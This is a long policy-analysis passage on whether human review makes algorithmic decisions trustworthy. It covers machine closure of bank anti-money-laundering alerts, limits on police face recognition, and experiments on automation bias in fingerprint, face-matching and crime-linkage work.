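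Showing that better design can make human review effective requires results from months of ordinary workload, because approval fatigue and loss of skill may not appear in an hour-long experiment. The legitimising effect of review is the hardest part to test, but records from places like Cambridge could help by showing how often officials refuse a tool once an agency has to justify it.

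## The case for automatic closure with oversight of the system

Many banks want software to close routine alerts without human review, while staff set the limits, test the system and investigate the rest. They think closing routine alerts takes so little judgement that a well-tested algorithm could do it even under Green's test.

### Why banks want machines to close alerts

One argument for automatic closure is that analysts spend most of their time on alerts that lead to no action. Weitz, who handled alerts at Standard Chartered, estimated that only 1 to 2 percent of them became SARs or led to other action, according to *Making machine learning work for AML*, an article from the trade publisher Risk.net. He asked why the industry was satisfied spending 98 percent of its time on the rest. His figure is one officer's estimate, and an alert that leads to no report isn't necessarily false, as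 NatWest's alerts about Fowler Oldfield showed.

Large numbers of false alerts may also make staff worse at spotting true ones. Jennifer Yager, who directs financial crime compliance at the American lender Valley Bank, cites this risk in DataRobot's *Valley bank reduces anti-money laundering false positive alerts by 22%*. Analysts are also inconsistent. At the end of a long shift, one might close an alert about the hair salon in Leeds that a colleague would have escalated. A fixed statistical model gives the same facts the same score every time, and the bank can rerun it to check. Language models are less consistent, as the repeat run of RiskTagger showed.

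Some alerts need hardly any judgement. ABA Banking Journal (2022) gives the example of a screening match on an irrelevant detail such as a street name. If a customer lives on Haddad Street and a sanctioned man is called Haddad, human review of the alert only adds delay.

Supporters can also point out that banks already let software dismiss nearly all payments. In the earlier worked example, the monitoring system raised no alert on 989,131 of 1,000,000 payments, and nobody looked at them. A police filter that hides irrelevant web pages does much the same. On this view, automatic closure only extends the practice to some of the payments that do raise alerts.

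### How automatic closure works

The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* describes the usual design. The bank trains a model on past alerts with known outcomes, and the model estimates how likely each new alert is to be true. Software closes the alerts that score below a threshold and sends the rest to analysts. No model separates true alerts from false ones perfectly, so managers have to decide how much suspicious behaviour they are willing to miss before they choose the threshold.

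The team that runs the system and the compliance or risk department that oversees it then check closed alerts at random. If they find a true alert, they can investigate it and ask why the model gave it a low score.

The bank also needs to test below the alert threshold, which is separate from the closure threshold. An analyst picks and investigates customers whose behaviour never raised an alert. Without this test, the bank would learn how well the model sorts alerts but nothing about laundering that never raised one.

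Because such samples are small, a bank can supplement them by extrapolating from higher-scoring alerts. Suppose 6 percent of alerts that score between 30 and 40 prove true, and 3 percent of those between 20 and 30. The bank might then expect about 1.5 percent of those between 10 and 20 to be true. This estimate is a guess about alerts nobody has read, and it will be too low if a new kind of laundering produces low scores.

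Drift is a model's loss of accuracy as customers and criminals change their behaviour. One warning sign would be a jump in the share of alerts that the model closes, say from 55 to 70 percent in a month. The Dutch Banking Association recommends periodic retraining, perhaps once a year, even without drift. If drift occurs, the bank must either retrain the model, and possibly validate it again, or withdraw it.

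Withdrawing the model is hard because every alert then goes back to the analysts, and a bank that has dismissed half its analysts will have a backlog within days. A credible withdrawal plan needs spare staff or an older set of closure rules that the bank has kept in working order.

### What the bank does with the time

Whether automatic closure catches more crime depends largely on how the institution uses the hours it saves. The worked example had 10,869 alerts, of which 880 were true, and reviewers wrongly closed 20 percent of the true ones. Suppose a model closes 60 percent of the false alerts and 3 percent of the true ones. That closes 6,019 alerts, including 26 true ones, and leaves 4,850 for staff.

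If the bank keeps all its analysts, they have more than twice as long for each alert. Suppose this halves their error rate to 10 percent. If the bank instead cuts staff in proportion to the drop in alerts, the time per alert stays the same, and the error rate presumably does too.

| True alerts | No automatic closure | Closure, same staff | Closure, fewer staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model closes | 0 | 26 | 26 |
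| Reviewers close | 176 | 85 | 171 |
| Bank reports | 704 | 769 | 683 |

The same model leads to 65 more reports in one case and 21 fewer in the other. For the number of reports to stay the same, reviewers' error rate has to fall from 20 to about 17.6 percent. The rates are invented, but a bank could estimate its own, and a supervisor could ask for them before accepting that the change improves detection.

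The example also qualifies the claim that automatic closure only moves the existing line between payments that analysts review and payments that they don't. About one in 230 of the closed alerts is laundering, compared with one in 4,500 of the payments that raised no alert, which the bank already ignores. A closed alert is therefore about 19 times as likely to be laundering.

In *Managing sanctions alert fatigue and strengthening Level 1 compliance controls*, Khan accepts much of the banks' complaint but rejects their remedy. He is a marketing lead at LatentBridge, which promotes AI for financial services compliance. He writes that analysts facing hundreds of poor matches per shift rubber-stamp them, yet he insists that AI should only recommend a closure and an analyst should always decide. It isn't clear why tired analysts would scrutinise a recommendation more carefully than the alert itself.

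Khan's proposed trial wouldn't settle the matter either. He would run the tool alongside staff for four to six weeks and aim for managers to agree with at least 80 percent of its recommendations. In the worked example, if a tool recommended closing every alert, a perfect reviewer would agree with 92 percent of its recommendations, which is above the target.

### Published results

DataRobot, which sells machine learning software, says its product cut false positive alerts by 22 percent at its customer Valley Bank. The figure does not measure how much money laundering went undetected.

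Even taken at face value, a 22 percent cut in false alerts is a modest gain. DataRobot puts the average share of false alerts at 95 percent. At that rate, 950 of every 1,000 alerts would be false, and the cut would leave 741. If the bank lost none of the 50 true alerts, the share of alerts that were true would rise from 5 to 6.3 percent. If it lost ten of them, the share would still rise slightly, to 5.1 percent, so this measure can improve even if the bank misses a fifth of the true cases.

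The Dutch Banking Association represents banks that have built such models, but its paper explains how to measure the models and gives no bank's results. The paper quotes the Dutch central bank as saying that AI and models help banks detect and investigate suspicious patterns, which supports using AI in monitoring generally but does not show that automatic closure works.

### What EU law allows

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) lets them take decisions by automated processes or AI on three conditions:

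1. The system processes only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, meaning its checks on who customers are and what they do.
2. There is "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to start, refuse or maintain a relationship with a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
3. The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

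Closing an alert is not among the decisions in the second condition, so the article appears to permit automatic closure. The condition would still require a person to be involved if closing an alert also lowered a customer's risk rating and the lower rating meant fewer checks.

Other articles may be more demanding. Under Article 69(2), banks must assess customers' transactions against any relevant fact they know or possess. A closure model that scores only payments would leave out anything branch staff had noticed, as NatWest's software did. Article 77 also requires banks to record each assessment, including the information they considered and the result, even when they report nothing. A score of 12 out of 100 with no record of the underlying facts would probably not satisfy that requirement.

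AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, is writing more detailed guidance. Its draft of 3 June 2026 covers the design of systems that detect suspicious activity through "appropriate manual or automated controls", according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026). Vestlane (2026), a software supplier, expects the final version in the fourth quarter of 2026.

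### What US rules allow

American rules require banks to run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training. They don't explicitly require a person to close each alert. But a bank must report a transaction that it has reason to suspect, and an alert may be part of that reason. If software wrongly closes the alert, the bank could still be liable for not reporting the transaction.

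FinCEN says the programme rule it proposed on 7 April 2026 would let banks shift resources from lower to higher risks, and would tell examiners not to substitute their subjective judgement for a bank's reasonably designed programme. The proposal also favours new technology, since FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank uses effective tools such as AI when deciding whether to take significant enforcement action, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*.

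Credit for using AI depends on the tool being effective, which a bank can't show from the number of alerts it has closed. A bank might still read the rule as encouragement to close more alerts by machine. The rule was still a proposal in late August, according to a tracker from the accounting firm BDO (2026). It would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final version, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026).

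On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk, which is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's output. In the text, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies ask banks to validate models, usually before first use, monitor them afterwards, and have independent experts challenge them. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. At the same time, the OCC, which supervises national banks, withdrew a 2021 statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering systems.

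Whether the guidance covers automatic closure depends on the tool. It covers statistical models that score alerts, but generally not simple rules, such as closing a name match when the dates of birth differ by over ten years, because these don't usually count as models. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving, so a bank that lets an agent close alerts must use its own governance practices to choose the controls. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information on these systems, but had not done so by July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

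Software could also file SARs automatically instead of closing alerts. In 2019 the OCC answered an unnamed bank that wanted to do this, without manual investigation, for cash structuring, which means splitting deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Treliant's *Greenlighting Bank's AML Automation Proposal, OCC Slowly Advances Innovation* calls the request one of the first real tests of American regulators' approach to innovation in this field. Automatic filing removes the risk that a reviewer dismisses a true alert, but it also turns every false alert into a report about an innocent customer.

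### Learning without outcomes

The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real-world outcomes. A lender can do this with a credit model by waiting to see who repays. Banks have no similar test for a model that closes alerts, because they seldom learn whether a SAR led to an arrest, a seizure or nothing.

According to the Dutch Banking Association, a bank may train its model to predict whether staff escalated an alert, whether the bank filed a SAR, or whether it dropped the customer. These labels are substitutes for actual laundering, and all of them record the bank's own decisions. A model with 95 percent recall on them would find 95 percent of what the bank previously thought worth pursuing, but possibly a much smaller share of the actual laundering.

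Supporters can reply that analysts don't receive this feedback either. An analyst who has closed 10,000 alerts may never have learned that one of them was wrong, so experience may not have taught them much. That is a good reason not to assume that human review is the safe option, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate, and an analyst can at least ask the salon for its invoices. Better feedback from FIUs and planted test cases with known answers would help both the analysts and the model.

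### Learning from old mistakes

If NatWest had trained a closure model on its alerts about Fowler Oldfield, the training data would have included ten examples in which a gold dealer with bags of cash was labelled harmless.

The worked example shows how badly this could distort a test. Reviewers reported 704 true alerts and wrongly closed another 176. In the worst case, a model trained on their decisions would learn to close all alerts like those 176, as well as 3 percent of the 704. Its recall would be 97 percent measured against the bank's own records, but only about 78 percent measured against all 880 true alerts.

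One reply is that banks can correct the records before training by having experienced investigators reopen a sample of old closures. They can also use anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour without needing labels, although the Dutch Banking Association warns that it usually produces more false positives. Investigating customers below the alert threshold may turn up types of laundering that the old rules missed.

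These remedies depend on careful review, and the association acknowledges that banks often do quicker, simplified reviews of samples, for example without contacting the customer. A review that skips this step won't reveal whether the salon's owner could have explained the cash. To correct its analysts' old mistakes, a bank needs to check cases more thoroughly than the analysts did.

The association also argues that a new system shouldn't have to catch every case the old one caught. It calls that standard, "no SAR left behind", unrealistic and proposes a net improvement instead, such as more SARs in total or fewer false positives. This is reasonable, but a count of SARs gives the same weight to a report about a small tax fraud as to one about a trafficking network, so the bank also needs to look at which cases it has stopped catching.

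### One fault in every case

Among twenty analysts, some will notice what others miss, but a single model repeats the same mistake every time. If it learns that payments to new phone companies are harmless, it will close the alert about the Leeds salon and about every other salon in the scheme. Criminals who discover this can keep using the same method. The same fault could also affect several banks if they buy the same product. According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, suppliers might not give banks the underlying code, data or methods.

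Supporters can answer that a uniform fault is easier to repair. Once a bank discovers the fault, it can find and reopen every alert that the model closed for the same reason. It can't do that with the scattered errors of analysts who have since left. The argument is convincing as long as the bank kept the data behind each closure and discovers the fault fairly soon.

Such an error is hard to find with a random sample. Suppose 12 of the 6,019 closed alerts concern the salons. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them less than half the time. The Dutch Banking Association therefore advises banks to sort missed cases by type of crime and check that no type is overrepresented. A bank could go further and sample each type separately, so that the few salon alerts aren't lost among thousands of mistaken name matches.

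### Customers who lose their accounts

Closing an alert usually helps the customer, who avoids questions about an innocent payment. Using the same scores to decide whose account to close is dangerous, because a customer may lose access to wages and bill payments over a pattern that nobody has explained to them.

Article 76 of the EU regulation will require meaningful human intervention in decisions about whether to keep a customer, and will give customers the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision. But the regulation also forbids a bank from telling customers that it has assessed a transaction for possible laundering or reported it. An explanation that leaves out the suspicious payment may be of little use to a customer who could have shown that the money came from selling a car. The Dutch Banking Association cites a court case involving bunq, a Dutch online bank, in which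 anti-money-laundering duties outweighed a customer's request for details of a model.

Account closures can also distort the model. If a bank trains the model on which customers it dropped, then uses the model's scores to decide whom to drop next, each round of closures will seem to confirm the last. To prevent this, the reviewer who approves a closure would need evidence other than the score.

Automatic closure may also help some customers more than others. Suppose a model closes 70 percent of false alerts about customers born in the Netherlands but only 40 percent of those about customers born abroad, because more of the second group send money overseas. Both groups benefit, but a false alert about someone born abroad is twice as likely to reach an analyst. The Dutch Banking Association suggests comparing false positive rates between groups and, where the difference isn't justified, correcting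 the data or adjusting the thresholds. A bank may need sensitive personal data to make that comparison, and the new regulation lets it process such data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards against discrimination.

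## The case for barring or limiting some tools

Green thinks some uses of algorithms should be off limits, whatever oversight an agency promises. Civil liberties groups take a similar view of face recognition. They want the law either to bar police from using it or to limit it to serious crimes and require approval from someone outside the police.

### Errors that steer an inquiry

Suppose a face search wrongly returns a man as the top match in a burglary case. Detectives show his photograph to the victim, who picks him out because he looks like the burglar, which is also why the software selected him. The detectives then look into his phone, his car and his friends, and anything slightly odd seems to confirm the match. Several people have reviewed the case, but none would have looked at this man without the software's mistake. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an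 opinion article, argues that someone who looks at the same photographs adds no independent evidence.

If later checks often fail to correct the first mistake, the surest protection is to run fewer searches against fewer photographs. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records and the passport database over 45 million images, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. If every stranger's photograph has the same small chance of resembling the offender, a search of the passport database will turn up about 2.7 times as many lookalikes as a search of the police database.

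Human review may also leave a tool's bias intact. According to Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office revealed in December 2025 that, at certain settings, the software for searching the police database had a false positive rate of 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.1 percent for white women. If reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors in both groups, the rates would fall to about 2 percent and 0.02 percent, but Black women would still be about 100 times as likely to be falsely matched.

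### A ban, an authorisation rule and an arrest rule

Campaigners make three demands, which would prevent different mistakes:

- A ban forbids police to use a tool, or to use it in a particular way, such as scanning crowds.
- An authorisation rule allows a search only for listed purposes and with the approval of a judge or another independent body.
- An arrest rule lets police run the search but forbids them to arrest someone on the strength of the match alone.

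Liberty, a British human rights organisation, and Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, want a ban on live face recognition but would accept narrow exceptions. They would limit retrospective police searches to "qualifying offences", the legal category that already governs how long police can keep DNA and fingerprints. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* describes these as sexual, violent, terrorism and burglary offences.

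| | Big Brother Watch | Liberty |
|---|---|---|
| Live search | Ban, or at least the EU's limits | Ban, with exceptions for the gravest cases |
| Retrospective search | Qualifying offences only | Qualifying offences only |
| Independent approval | Any live search that the law still allows, and retrospective searches that use images or databases from outside the police | All live searches, but not feasible for retrospective ones |
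| Passport and driving licence photographs | No searches | No searches, or only in extreme cases with independent approval |

Big Brother Watch is not asking for a complete ban. Jasleen Chaggar, its senior legal and policy officer, said in a statement from the group that there "may be a place" for retrospective search if the law limits it in the same way as DNA and fingerprinting. She was responding to a police inspectorate report which found that some officers had treated the software's scores as entirely accurate.

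The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported San Francisco's 2019 ban on the use of face recognition by city departments, including the police. The ACLU also represented the man whose 2024 settlement with Detroit set a rule on arrests there.

### Which mistakes each rule would prevent

Burglary is a qualifying offence, so the limit that both British groups propose would have allowed the search that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest. Under Big Brother Watch's plan, an independent body would also have had to approve the search, because the image came from CCTV. But that body would have decided before the software returned a match, so it couldn't have deferred to the false match or spotted it.

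A rule requiring supporting evidence before an arrest would have addressed the mistake more directly, but only if the officers' own comparison of the two images didn't count as that evidence. Otherwise, police could have satisfied the rule by comparing the images again.

Big Brother Watch's list of qualifying offences does not include fraud, so its limit would have ruled out a search like the one that led police to wrongly link the Tennessee woman Angela Lipps to bank fraud. The limit would also stop financial crime investigators from running a photograph on a fake identity card through the software, even when they had no other way to identify the face. Someone who weighs missed offenders as heavily as wrongful arrests may find this too strict.

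Liberty may be too quick to dismiss independent approval for retrospective searches. Police run about 25,000 of these a month. If each approval took ten minutes, the work would take 50,000 hours a year, or about 30 full-time staff, and fewer if the law limited searches to serious crimes. That many staff would be affordable, but in ten minutes an official could do little more than check that the form lists a qualifying offence.

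Both groups want stricter rules for live search than for retrospective search, mainly because live search scans everyone who walks past. That objection would apply even if the system made no errors. When there is an error, though, a false retrospective match can do more damage to the person it names. In a live search, the person is standing in front of an officer and can show identification. Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police misidentified near London Bridge, was held up for almost 30 minutes. A retrospective match can bring police to someone's door weeks after a crime in a town they have never visited.

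### The police and government reply

Ministers and police chiefs say the benefits of facial recognition justify keeping it, with better safeguards. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called it the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching. The Metropolitan Police credit live cameras with more than 3,000 arrests in two years, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

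The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, while crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the previous year. It also reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The announcement gives no figure for missing people found, although even Liberty would allow live search for some missing people.

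Supporters can also point to accuracy and public opinion. According to POST, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Home Office research found that 64 percent of the public supported police use of face recognition and 11 percent opposed it. About 0.5 percent of the Metropolitan Police's alerts, which are what officers act on, were wrong. The force's false positive rate of 0.0003 percent is much lower because it is a share of all the faces scanned. In a trial in Western Australia, eight of 209 alerts (3.8 percent) were wrong. Neither force's figures include wanted people who passed the cameras unrecognised.

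### What the figures need beside them

Arrest totals from facial recognition deployments can include people police would have caught anyway. Suffolk police recorded four arrests across three live deployments in August 2026, but two were made during a deployment when the software raised no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

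The fall in crime in Croydon has the same problem. The government says knife crime has fallen by 11 percent across the country since the last general election, so at least some crime was falling without the cameras. If crime in similar parts of London fell by 8 percent over the same months, the cameras could explain only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's 10.5 percent fall, and even that might be due to the officers who worked alongside them.

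Search volumes are even less informative. Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, but a search counts toward that total whether it solved a murder or named the wrong man. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

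Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded its unit of "super recognisers" (officers with an exceptional memory for faces), obtained a rare comparison of software and people. He used a freedom of information request to find out how the force had identified suspects in images over a year. Software made 2,126 of the 10,431 identifications and people made the other 80 percent, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Neville asks why the force is spending money on technology instead of staff. His figures don't settle that question because they leave out how many images each method was tried on, how long each took and how many identifications were wrong.

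The government is paying to triple the number of live face recognition vans, and it could test them better by choosing at random which areas get them first. Researchers could then compare crime and arrests in those areas with areas still waiting, provided both had the same number of extra officers. For retrospective search, they could give the same images from unsolved cases to detectives with and without the software, then count correct identifications, false ones and hours spent.

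Even with better figures, people could disagree about whether scanning a crowd is acceptable. Police in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight scanned 406,001 faces in a year and recorded 26 arrests, or about one for every 15,600 faces. Even if every arrest was sound and depended on the cameras, some people might think the arrests didn't justify checking everyone else.

### Limits in force

The EU's AI Act, which both British groups cite as a model, bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police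 can start first and apply within 24 hours. The ban has applied since February 2025, unlike the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

For retrospective search, Big Brother Watch's proposal goes further than the Act, which exempts many initial identifications from authorisation.

Some places combine the demands. A 2021 law in Maine bars most government use of face recognition but lets police request a search when they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person committed a serious crime. Under the same law, a match alone doesn't justify an arrest. Western Australia's police allow live search, but under their policy an alert alone isn't grounds for arrest.

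British courts have not imposed a ban. In April 2026 the High Court found that the Metropolitan Police's revised live search policy constrained officers enough, so it dismissed a challenge brought by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch.

### The planned British law

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a law on police use of face recognition, a statutory code of practice and an independent watchdog. The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology if it broke the rules. Police would have to use tools that had passed independent tests for bias. The announcement does not mention independent approval of individual searches or a rule on arrests.

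Under the plan, police could use face recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". That may not restrict live search much. According to Liberty, every watchlist the Metropolitan Police used in 2025 held between 14,919 and 16,883 people. Officers could plausibly believe that at least one person on a list that long might be on any busy London street. Twelve groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, want police to justify believing that a particular person will be at the location and to have tried other ways of finding them, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*.

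The government also disagrees with campaigners about who should use face recognition and for what. Its plan covers "other public bodies" as well as law enforcement, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Big Brother Watch can hardly imagine HMRC, the tax authority, needing the technology to enforce the law. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she wouldn't expect police to use it over an unpaid parking fine. But the government believes the seriousness of a crime shouldn't be the only test, and it plans to use live face recognition for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

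In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail on how police would measure necessity and proportionality, which rules would be in the law itself and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament when he made the statement on 17 November.

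### Where campaigners and sceptics part

Sceptics of human review and campaigners agree that a promise of review is a poor reason to allow a tool, and both want decisions about these tools to be made in public.

Opponents of police face recognition differ on what would change their minds. If experiments showed that officers made better decisions with face recognition than without it, Green would have less reason to object to retrospective search. Big Brother Watch would still oppose live search, because even a flawless system would check the identity of everyone who passed. Fewer false matches also might not persuade people to attend events where police use live face recognition. Liberty cites a 2019 survey by the London Policing Ethics Panel in which 38 percent of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from such events.

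Campaigners also place more trust in human judgement at the authorisation stage. But a judge who approves hundreds of similar requests a week may stop reading them closely, as bank analysts do with alerts. Sceptics would want to know how many requests the judge refuses, and whether the judge approves planted requests that break the rules.

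## Whether investigators defer to machine output

Researchers can test both investigators and judges by planting errors in machine output. But professionals may behave differently if they know they are being watched, which is why many experiments use members of the public instead. These volunteers may find the task harder than investigators would, and they have less reason to care about the answer.

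### The order of a list

Fingerprint examiners are an exception. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a mark from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of the most similar prints, each with a score, much as a face search does. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) sent altered lists to 23 experienced examiners as part of their normal casework. The examiners didn't know they were in a study.

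The lists covered 160 marks and had 10 or 20 candidates each. Most didn't contain the right print, because most real searches don't find one. When a list did contain it, Dror and Wertheim put it first, near the top, near the bottom or last, and varied its position between examiners for the same mark. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons. In further experiments, they changed the scores, or both the scores and the order.

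The order of the list influenced the examiners, but the scores of the matching prints did not. When examiners declared a false match, they were more likely to have picked a print near the top, sometimes when the right print was further down. The position of the right print also affected how often they wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on the comparison.

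Looking hardest at the top candidate is sensible in ordinary work, because that candidate is the most likely to be right, but it is dangerous when the person who left the mark isn't in the database. Dror and Wertheim left out high-quality marks, so their examiners' error rates wouldn't apply to easy cases. But their database held only about 3,000 sets of prints, and a larger one returns wrong candidates that look more like the mark. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, examiners wrongly identified a man whose print came up in a search of tens of millions of sets.

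### Labels and scores on faces

Face-matching experiments measure the machine's influence more precisely. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces and no time limit. One group judged the pairs unaided. The others saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which some believed came from a computer and some from another person. For each pair, about half of these volunteers saw the right label and half the wrong one. The analysis left out 33 people who misjudged an easy pair of celebrity photographs.

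| Label | Pairs of different people judged the same | Pairs of the same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers accepted 25 percent of false matches with one label, 17 percent with the other and 19 percent with no label, so the labels clearly had an effect. If officers behaved like these volunteers, most of the false matches they approved would come from their own difficulty with unfamiliar faces, and the software's label would add about six approvals for every 100 false matches they reviewed.

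A label could cause errors in two ways. It could distract people from the faces, so that they became worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Or it could leave that ability intact but change how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing such judgements, separates the two. If H is the share of matching pairs that people judge the same, F is the share of non-matching pairs that they judge the same, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

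- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Higher sensitivity means that people are better at telling matching faces from non-matching ones, and a lower criterion means that they need less resemblance to say "same". Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same person" label and 1.38 with the other, a difference small enough to be chance. The criterion was clearly lower with the "same person" label (0.05) than with the other (0.27). The volunteers apparently studied the faces just as well with either label but accepted less resemblance when they were led to expect a match. This fits the second of Skitka's explanations, that people look at contrary information but give it too little weight.

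The volunteers deferred to the label about equally whether they thought a computer or a person had supplied it. Changing it from "different people" to "same person" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when they thought it came from a computer and by 8.3 points when they thought it came from a person. Beforehand, 18 percent had said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face, while 8 percent had said they distrusted a computer's. A second officer who sees a colleague's verdict before comparing the photographs may therefore be influenced as much as one who sees the software's.

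Telling people to disregard the label may not help. In an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, the labels were right on 60 percent of trials, wrong on 20 percent and "unresolved" on the rest. Participants did worse on the trials with wrong labels even though they had been told to ignore the labels, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

Confidence scores have a less certain effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people online a surveillance image of a robber and three candidates from an invented face search, none of whom was the robber. The candidates had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most like the robber, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others.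 But when they had to identify the robber, they chose the three about equally often.

Dror and Wertheim offer a possible explanation, which is that a bias can add weight to one side of a decision without adding enough to change it, and so matters most in close cases. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment also has two flaws. The candidate with the highest score always came first, so the higher ratings may have come from the order instead of the score. Only 21 participants passed an attention check, so the analysis also includes those who failed it.

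Two other results from the same experiment may matter more to police. About three-quarters of participants named one of the three innocent men, although they could have answered "none of them". In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with personal details, also assigned at random, and participants most often picked the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. An officer who opens a candidate's criminal record before comparing the faces could make the same mistake even without seeing a score.

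### Skill at the task and knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who understand AI defer to it less. They studied about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

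Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Other factors had modest effects. Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch in a harder round, and 1.7 points more likely when told that the AI had been tested extensively.

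The curve shows how willing participants were to change an answer, which isn't the same as automation bias, because changing was right when the advice was correct. Its upper end is also uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five untimed practice rounds, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice, unlike a detective who can compare dates of birth.

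Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) later gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, while the comparison group did so 9 percent of the time.

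Those rates include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These figures still understate the effect, because they include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and the advice could not mislead them. If first answers were as accurate as their practice answers (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for the public), cadets were misled in roughly 10 percent of the rounds in which they could have been, and the public in roughly 35 percent.

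Military education may explain some of the gap, but the comparison can't establish that. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also knew more about AI, although AI knowledge and experience didn't predict who followed wrong advice in an analysis that controlled for group. No serving officers or intelligence analysts took part. The test also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

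Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high, because it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice when their first answer was right, the AI's advice matched it and they kept it. The cadets had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516 of them, so it must include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

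### Serving analysts and a crime linkage tool

Investigators usually have more information than an image and a recommendation. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, watched six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency use software on real sexual offences. Their unit looks for series of such offences by the same person, and its database holds around 37,000 cases.

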